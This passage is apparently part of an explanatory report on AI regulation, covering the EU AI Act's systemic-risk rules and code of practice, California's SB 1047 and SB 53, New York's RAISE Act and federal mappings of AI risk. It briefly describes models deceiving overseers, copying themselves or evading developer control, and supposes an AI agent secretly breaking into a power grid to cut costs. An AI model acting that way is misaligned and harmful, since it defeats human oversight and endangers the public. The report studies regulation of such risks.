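The exclusion does not cover law enforcement, so the armed police robots that worried Heyns in 2013 would come under the Act. The Act would not restrict them much, because its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and software that assesses evidence, but not the use of force. The boundary between law enforcement and national security is also blurred, since a police unit and an intelligence service may use the same software to watch the same terrorism suspect. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, traces the exclusion's wording to the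 last stage of negotiations and expects legal uncertainty. A future court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) reviewed the preliminary agreement on the Act from December 2023 and found three gaps, one of which was the exclusion of military AI. The paper lists 12 political risks from AI, including an arms race, AI weapons, deepfakes and privacy violations, but mostly leaves out rogue AI to concentrate on immediate dangers. Its abstract misdates the Act's adoption to March 2023. Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024, and the member states' governments followed on May 21, according to European Sources Online, a library of EU documents. The criticism of the military exclusion still applies to the final law, though a product-safety law was never likely to regulate military AI.

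The European Parliament has called for limits on autonomous weapons outside the AI Act, in non-binding resolutions. In 2014 it voted 534 to 49 for a resolution calling for a ban on weapons that can strike without human intervention. In September 2018 it voted 566 to 47 to urge governments to start negotiating a treaty. A January 2021 resolution passed more narrowly, by 364 to 274, and accepted lethal autonomous systems as a last resort if people kept control of them.

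Parliament had more success restricting funding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. It exempts defensive countermeasures. Member states can still build such weapons with their own money, but the funding ban is binding, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced any binding limits.

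### General-purpose models after ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended purpose, so it had no obvious place for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and explain chemistry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, the member states' governments adopted rules for general-purpose AI that they had been drafting since before the release. Parliament proposed stricter duties for the developers of the underlying models in June 2023.

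That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of these duties with self-regulation. France and Germany feared that binding rules would hold back their companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of the few in Europe that trained large models. The negotiators compromised on December 9, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Every developer of a general-purpose model must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and business customers. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must look for severe dangers and reduce them.

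The Act covers general-purpose models and never mentions AGI. A general-purpose model only has to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as a rough indication for models that generate language, pictures or video. Many ordinary chatbots qualify. If a company built AGI and sold it in the EU, the AI Office would presumably treat it as another general-purpose model with systemic risk. An advantage of this approach is that regulators would not have to agree on a definition of AGI first.

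### What "systemic risk" means

Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In banking, the term has a different meaning: a risk that could bring down the whole financial system.

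Severity alone is not enough, because the risk must also be linked to the most advanced models. Urbina's drug-discovery model, for example, would not qualify because it did only one kind of work. A chatbot that repeated the same prejudice to 100 million people might qualify if it was advanced enough.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* shows that lawmakers wanted the term "systemic risk" to cover many kinds of harm. Its examples include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that governments had used in the nonbinding Bletchley declaration a few weeks before negotiators reached their deal on the Act.

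Nobody can measure all these risks before a model exists, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. It presumes that a model has the relevant abilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing at the time.

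Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The table shows the same calculation for two later models, using the figures their developers published.

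| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 380% |

Training on ten thousand of the best AI chips of 2023 would reach the threshold in about a month. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill in the US Senate sets its limit ten times higher, so it would not cover Llama 3.1.

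Arda thought the EU's threshold was too high. Growth in computing power has since weakened this complaint, because many companies can now easily reach a level that only the very largest models exceeded in 2023. But DeepSeek-V3 supports the complaint, since it performed about as well as some of the leading models of its day with a third of the computing power set by the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the size of the model and the quality of its data among the factors to consider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is harmless. The threshold therefore sets the default classification,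 and an official or company that wants a different one has to produce evidence.

Arda's third complaint, that the Act is too lenient toward open-source models, holds mainly for less powerful ones, whose developers can skip some of the paperwork. Open-source models with systemic risk get no such exemption. That makes sense because developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so testing before release matters even more than for a model that stays on a company's own servers.

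### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without explaining how. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that developers should test a model before its first release, including by trying to make it misbehave. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

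The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers

Before releasing a model, a company has to imagine how each kind of harm could happen and test the model for the abilities that harm would require. For loss of control, it might check whether the model deceives its overseers or tries to copy itself to another computer. The company compares the results with limits it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back or add safeguards and test again. It then sends a report to the AI Office. This process resembles what 16 companies promised in Seoul and has the same weakness, which is that each company chooses its own limits. But now a regulator can read the company's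 reasoning and ask questions.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, signing does not guarantee that a company has obeyed the law.

Companies must now test for the risk of losing control of AI, which the Act's drafters did not address in 2021. The same chapter covers terrorists and criminals using AI to make weapons, but it still does not cover armies' own autonomous weapons.

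### The fight over the list

Recital 110 also mentions discrimination, privacy and false content, which are not among the four. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a main risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of risks that companies could consider but did not have to. The final code is somewhat stricter. Companies must consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democracy, sexual deepfakes and the concentration of power. If a company concludes that a risk is not systemic, it does not have to analyze it further.

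Rights groups objected to this weaker tier. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest at how little it did for reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. Their argument is persuasive because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights.

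The technology companies mainly wanted fewer duties. Meta called an early draft of the code of practice unworkable and refused to sign the final version, arguing that it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained about the copyright rules. Its choice suggests that companies disliked some other duties more than tests for catastrophic risks. Many had already promised similar tests, while a strict copyright policy could reduce the data available to them for training.

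Safety researchers had more influence on the code than they usually have. The Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Many safety researchers wanted outsiders to test the models, since a company has an interest in passing its own product. The code requires independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already found safe or when a company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

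There are reasonable arguments for the shorter list. EU law already prohibits discrimination and protects personal data, and the Act's high-risk compartment covers biased hiring software. Hardly any other law deals with a model that escapes its developer's control, so the code arguably fills a gap. A safety team that has to study 15 risks may also study each one badly.

Rights groups can reply that a bias in one model may spread to hundreds of products, and that no single employer would notice the pattern. The developer is much better placed to find it. The case for leaving bias to the high-risk rules also depends on those rules being in force, but the EU postponed them in July 2026.

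### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which legislators adopted on July 8, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Without standards, a developer of hiring software would have had to guess how much testing for bias was enough. The following schedule combines the original timetable with the amendments.

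| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most bans, including the one on face scraping |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Disclosure of deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; marking by generators that were on sale before August |
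| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, 16 months late |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year late |

Companies and rights groups had both expected the high-risk rules to be the core of the Act. For now, the Act requires a developer to test whether its most advanced model can help with nerve agents, but not to show that its hiring software treats women fairly. Older equality and data protection laws still apply to that software. The wait may last longer than the table shows. A system on sale before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers who want to avoid the rules therefore have a reason to start selling before December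 2027 and to limit later design changes.

The amendments relaxed other duties too. Employers now only have to take steps to help staff who work with AI learn about it, rather than ensure that they understand it sufficiently. But the amendments also gave the AI Office power over many systems built on general-purpose models. It can now impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day that the company refuses to cooperate.

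Legislators acted much faster on sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok caused an international scandal because it had been turning photographs of real women into sexualized images at users' request on the social network X. The amended law prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban took effect less than five months after legislators adopted it.

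Whether the ban covers an image generator depends on what its maker intended and what precautions it took. An app that advertises "undressing" photographs is illegal because that is its purpose. A general image generator is illegal if users can easily and repeatedly get such pictures from it and its maker has not taken reasonable measures, such as filters and refusal training, to prevent this. A generator with good safeguards stays legal even if a skilled user retrains it to remove them. But the maker must respond once it learns that people are getting around the safeguards in simpler ways.

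America's Take It Down Act covers the people who post such images and the websites that host them. The EU's ban also covers the company whose AI makes the picture, so it can prevent some images from being made. Its effect on private users is less certain, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law may apply instead to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. The AI Office enforces the ban against companies like xAI that build both the model and the chatbot, so the same officials now handle fake nudes and loss of control over AI.

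## State laws on catastrophic AI risk, and Washington's response

The EU's AI Office now handles both fake nudes and loss of control over AI, but no American office does. State legislators have written separate laws on catastrophic risk, which apply only to developers of the largest models. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

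### Three definitions of a catastrophe

The table compares *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both from AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, with the amended RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
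| Deaths | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million from a cyberattack or crime | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable harms | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model with no meaningful oversight; a model evading control | Same as SB 53 |
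| Models | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations costing over $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Be able to shut the model down, follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, hold back any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish test summaries with each new model, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish test summaries, register with a new state office, report incidents within 72 hours |
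| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, built on one of the largest models, to cut the company's electricity bill. Without anyone's knowledge, the agent breaks into the regional grid's control system and causes a blackout during a heat wave. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $700 million.

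- **SB 1047.** This is a "critical harm", because an attack on critical infrastructure did more than $500 million of damage. Nobody has to decide whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties".
- **SB 53.** The damage is too small, but the number of deaths is large enough, and the model attacked without meaningful oversight. The definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", so the developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.
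- **RAISE Act as amended.** The result is the same as under SB 53, but the developer has to report the incident sooner.

The blackout would not have met the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators first passed it. That definition required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage.

The answers would change if a hacker had caused the same blackout by following the model's instructions. SB 1047 covered models that give "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act probably would not count this as a catastrophe, because a person directed the attack and their clause on expert help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 sets a clear numerical threshold for deaths, but it probably leaves out a likely way of causing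 them.

### Weapons without killer robots, loss of control without AGI

When these laws refer to weapons, they mean weapons that AI helps people make. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon used a model to choose targets and a lawful strike killed 60 civilians, neither definition would apply. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A private group's autonomous weapon could fall under the clause on murder without human oversight, but only if one of the largest models controlled it, rather than the specialized software such weapons usually use.

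The laws deal with loss of control more directly, although neither uses the term AGI. Their definitions of catastrophe include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a loss of control that injures even one person. If a model deceives them to get around monitoring, they must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They need not report deception during a test designed to provoke it.

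Companies can lose control of a model before they sell it, so both laws also cover internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This could give officials some warning about AI that automates AI research, though the summaries are confidential and the companies assess the risk themselves.

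"Evading control" has no further definition, but its breadth matters less here than in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because a minor failure such as a chatbot answering in the wrong language does not create a risk of killing 50 people. Like the EU, the states avoided having to define AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill in September 2026 that would ban "artificial superintelligence", so it has to define that term.

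### The arguments over SB 1047

California legislators considered dozens of AI bills in 2024. SB 1047 drew national attention because of opposition from Silicon Valley, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Many critics called the harms speculative, since no AI model had caused anything like mass casualties. Newsom wrote that a California-only law might be warranted but must rest on "empirical evidence and science", as Legal Dive reported. Supporters could reply that the clearest evidence would come only from a catastrophe itself, and that the bill would have made developers test for the danger beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. But the bill would also have barred developers from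 releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed the attorney general to sue for damages.

Newsom's other main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Urbina's drug-discovery model, which proposed the nerve agent VX, is a good example, but it is a reason to regulate some small models as well as the large ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That approach suits hiring software better than biological weapons, where the dangerous use may be a private conversation that no regulator has classified in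 advance.

The dispute over open models was harder to resolve. Critics feared that companies releasing models for anyone to download would be responsible for whatever strangers did with them. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to recall downloaded copies. Another company that retrained the model using more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have become responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications did not create an unreasonable risk. Since retraining can remove a model's refusals at little cost, this duty could have discouraged companies from releasing their most capable models openly. Whether that would have been desirable depends on how dangerous such models are.

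SB 1047 posed less direct risk to small firms. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* pointed out that the bill's requirements covered only models costing more than $100 million. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, developers below that level would have faced only some whistleblower rules, while those above it would have had to meet the ordinary legal standard of reasonable care. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build their products on open models that larger companies pay to train.

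### What changed before SB 53

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote SB 53 to follow the report's approach. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to him.

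The danger was also harder to dismiss as speculation by then, because several developers had added safeguards against biological weapons to their own models.

The biggest change was in what the bill required. SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Legislators wrote into the law that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the new duties were mostly familiar to them. The bill also became milder as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and lightened the duties of developers with under $500 million in revenue. At the same time, they widened the definition of catastrophe, which an earlier Assembly analysis shows had started at more than 100 deaths.

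SB 53's weaker duties explain why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047 better than the idea that his main concern was small models escaping regulation. SB 53 applies to the same size of model as SB 1047 did, and its revenue threshold exempts some developers from most of the duties, so that concern would have given him at least as much reason to veto it.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, equal to 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the pro-regulation advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objects that enforcement will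 depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills that partly address this problem by setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it.

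The compromise copied most of SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can write further rules. A bill in the New York Senate would require this office to set minimum standards for safety plans, so that a company could no longer comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in committee as of May 2026.

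### Deepfakes, privacy and jobs in separate bills

Legislators in both states addressed present harms in other bills during the same sessions. The table lists examples and what the governor or legislature did with each.

| Session | Catastrophic risk | Deepfakes | Privacy | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | SB 1047: vetoed | Limits on digital replicas of performers: signed | Privacy rights extended to personal data in AI systems: signed | Rules against biased hiring software: no final vote |
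| California, 2025 | SB 53: signed | Heavier penalties for sexual deepfakes: signed | Browser setting to refuse the sale of personal data: signed | Human review before software can get someone fired: vetoed |
| New York, 2025 | RAISE Act: signed, then weakened | Disclosure of synthetic performers in advertisements: signed | Stricter protection of health data: vetoed | No major new law |

In 2024, GZERO Media contrasted Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with his approval of the bills protecting performers. The official summary in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mentions deepfakes only because an existing law required officials to study them. ZwillGen (2025) describes the same division across the country, with some states considering bills on the largest models and others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment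 or automated decisions. Catastrophic risk is the less common subject. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer decisions.

Separate bills have practical advantages. California's constitution limits each statute to one subject, although courts interpret this rule loosely. Actors worried about digital doubles and biologists worried about viruses also want duties placed on different companies. A combined bill would have faced the opponents of both measures, and Newsom could not have signed one measure without the other.

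A Texas act of June 2025 prohibits AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or violence or to discriminate unlawfully. It also restricts how state agencies use biometric data to identify people. It does not address loss of control over AI, and it has no rules specifically for the most advanced models.

Rules on present harms have fared no better than rules on catastrophe. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. The employment bills in the table did worse than those on deepfakes, perhaps because they would have restricted ordinary employers as well as technology companies and people who abuse their products.

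### What state committees discussed

Many states ask a committee to study AI before they legislate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines how these committees describe AI's benefits and risks. The researchers searched for committees in all 50 states, found them in 31, and analyzed the 18 that had published a report. Several of them developed a list of codes from seven of the reports, and one then applied it to all 18.

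The researchers scored each report from zero to two for how thoroughly it discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. For government services, the reports together earned 30 of 36 possible points on benefits and 21 on risks. The reports mentioned no risks for agriculture. The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in a large academic collection.

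| Risk | Academic sources that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Worse jobs and greater inequality | 41% | 44% |
| Loss or misuse of private information | 59% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

The study's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but the 16% in its table is more plausible, since three out of 18 reports is just under 17%. The academic sources are also a demanding comparison, because the collection includes only works that set out to classify AI risks, which was not the aim of a committee on farming and public services.

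Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the reports "framed harms as individual rather than systemic". When committees discussed biased algorithms, for example, they mostly recommended assessing each model. Such an assessment could reveal that a lender's software rejects too many Black applicants, but it would do little about the decades of unequal pay and housing that make those applicants' records look worse. The finding is plausible, but it is an interpretation from the study's discussion section. The researchers did not count how many harms the reports described as individual or systemic.

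The laws on catastrophic risk have a similar limit, though they address much larger harms. SB 53 counts only deaths and damage from "a single incident". The law would not treat it as a catastrophe if AI slowly eliminated a million jobs, or if thousands of people died one at a time after following a chatbot's medical advice.

The study poorly represents the two states with the most developed laws on catastrophic risk, so the zero for AI pursuing its own goals also doesn't mean that every state ignored loss of control. New York is not among the 18 states, and for California the study used a 2023 report on generative AI in government, not the 2025 expert report that prepared the way for SB 53. Most of the other states have passed laws on bias and deepfakes but none on models that escape control, so the numbers fit their legislation well.

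### Washington's attempt to override the states

Technology companies had asked for national rules to replace state ones, arguing that 50 different laws would be costly to follow. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The order could not cancel state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* treats her signing as part of this dispute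 over who should govern AI.

Under the order, the proposed federal law should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions would probably protect laws against sexual deepfakes of children, but they don't cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The exemptions reflect political popularity more than the size of the possible harm, partly for the same reasons that helped the Take It Down Act pass Congress.

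The argument for a single national rule is strongest for catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone make a virus in Ohio endangers people in California too, and a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. But overriding state law leaves a gap in regulation unless Congress replaces it. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the national standard partly because a weak federal law could prevent states from passing stronger ones. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026, but Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state laws.

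California and New York prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both states can let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's. SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Licensing in practice

While trying to stop state regulation, the administration began to control the release of the most advanced models itself. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary program for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

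On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, though it allowed their release to certain trusted partners. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, which may explain why a rule about foreign access could affect American customers too. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

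*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. The system resembles the licensing that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023, but Congress never voted for it.

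The federal arrangement is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because officials can keep a model off the market before any court has considered it. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged first whether its model was too dangerous to release, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. Federal officials describe the problem as national security, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, so the arrangement fits an administration that rejects broader AI safety rules. The same test could still detect abilities that would make a loss of control more dangerous.

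Federal agencies are better equipped than a state office for some of this work because they know more about weapons and foreign hackers. Publishing every detail of a test could help an attacker, but secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for public criticism did not concern the export controls, and OpenAI's limited release suggests that officials were not singling out Anthropic in June. But without published criteria, a developer cannot easily tell whether officials are holding back its model because of a test result or a political dispute. The administration was still refusing to release information about the program in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

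## Which risks US government documents cover: the MIT mapping

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures which risks get official attention in 684 federal documents about AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. The study builds on a mapping project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The documents come from AGORA, a collection run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

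### Breadth and depth

The MIT project divides the dangers of AI into 24 kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, read each document and gave it a score for each kind of risk:

- **1 (no coverage).** The document does not mention the risk.
- **2 (minimal coverage).** It mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures.
- **3 (good coverage).** It sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

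A document counts as covering a risk only if it discusses the risk itself, so an order to buy armed drones should score 1 on weapons unless it also treats them as dangerous.

Hung and colleagues calculate two measures from the scores. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3. On privacy, for example, 136 documents scored 2 and 48 scored 3, so 184 mentioned it. Breadth is therefore 184 / 684, or 26.9%, and depth is 48 / 184, or 26.1%. The two measures can differ widely, since a risk that only one document mentioned would have a depth of 100% if that document covered it thoroughly.

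The table gives both measures for five kinds of risk, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and mass harm | 112 (or 160) | 16.4% (or 23.4%) | 48 (or 62) | 42.9% (or 38.8%) |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 (or 112) | 23.4% (or 16.4%) | 62 (or 48) | 38.8% (or 42.9%) |
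| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Employment and inequality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |

The first two rows have alternative figures because the appendix mistakenly prints the definition of weapons and mass harm under the label for fraud, and the definition of fraud under the label for weapons. The main figures follow the labels, which Hung and colleagues use consistently elsewhere. However, the labels may be wrong, because a related survey of experts numbers the two categories in a way that matches the definitions.

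Some conclusions hold either way. More documents mention privacy than weapons, but at least as many cover weapons in detail as cover privacy in detail. AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to the fear of losing control, gets very little attention, and so do job losses. In six years, only ten documents described substantial measures against such AI, and only seven described them against job losses.

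The division between well-covered and neglected risks therefore doesn't match the one between present harms and future catastrophes. Privacy violations and lost jobs are both present harms, but five times as many documents mention privacy. Hung and colleagues observe that risks that fit established regulatory categories tend to get more attention. Neglected risks tend to be technically or politically complex, build up indirectly, or have nobody clearly responsible for them.

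State officials seem to discuss jobs more than federal officials do, since nearly half of the state committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied mention worse jobs and inequality. Part of the difference comes from the type of document, because a committee report usually surveys AI in general, while a federal bill may concern a single program.

### Where deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AGI fall

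None of the three has its own category. Deepfakes are spread over several, depending on their purpose. Sexual deepfakes of adults belong mainly under fraud and manipulation, whose definition includes impersonation and "humiliating or sexual imagery". A faked speech meant to swing an election fits better under disinformation, surveillance and influence, which 130 documents mention (19.0%). Sexual images of children fall under toxic content, a category with only 38 mentions but the greatest depth of any, at 44.7%. One document can count in all three categories, so adding the numbers would not give a total for deepfakes.

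Autonomous weapons have the opposite problem, because they share the category "weapons and mass harm" with malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rule for armed drones, a warning about AI-written computer viruses and a bill on engineered germs would each add one to the same count. UN diplomats discuss only the first of these in their talks on autonomous weapons, and California's law on catastrophic risk is mostly about the other two. The 112 or 160 documents could therefore include very few on autonomous weapons.

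Hung and colleagues also scored how well the documents cover 14 sectors of the economy and government. National security appears in 415 documents, more than any other sector, and 282 of them cover it in detail. At most 160 documents discuss weapons and mass harm as a risk, so at least 255 of the 415 deal with national security without discussing that risk. Many of those concern other matters, such as diplomacy or research, but the government still writes about AI for defense much more often than about the dangers of AI weapons.

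AGI risks are split between at least two categories, AI pursuing its own goals and "dangerous capabilities". The second, which 123 documents (18.0%) mention, covers deception, self-copying and AI that helps develop AI. It also covers skill at designing weapons, so a document about chatbots and nerve agents could count here without mentioning AGI.

A document that treats AGI as a prize to win before China does might count under neither of these categories but under "competitive dynamics", the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. This category appears in 251 documents (36.7%), but only 16.3% of those cover it well. A language model could easily mistake a wish to win the race for a warning about racing, which may explain part of the high count.

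### The larger mapping

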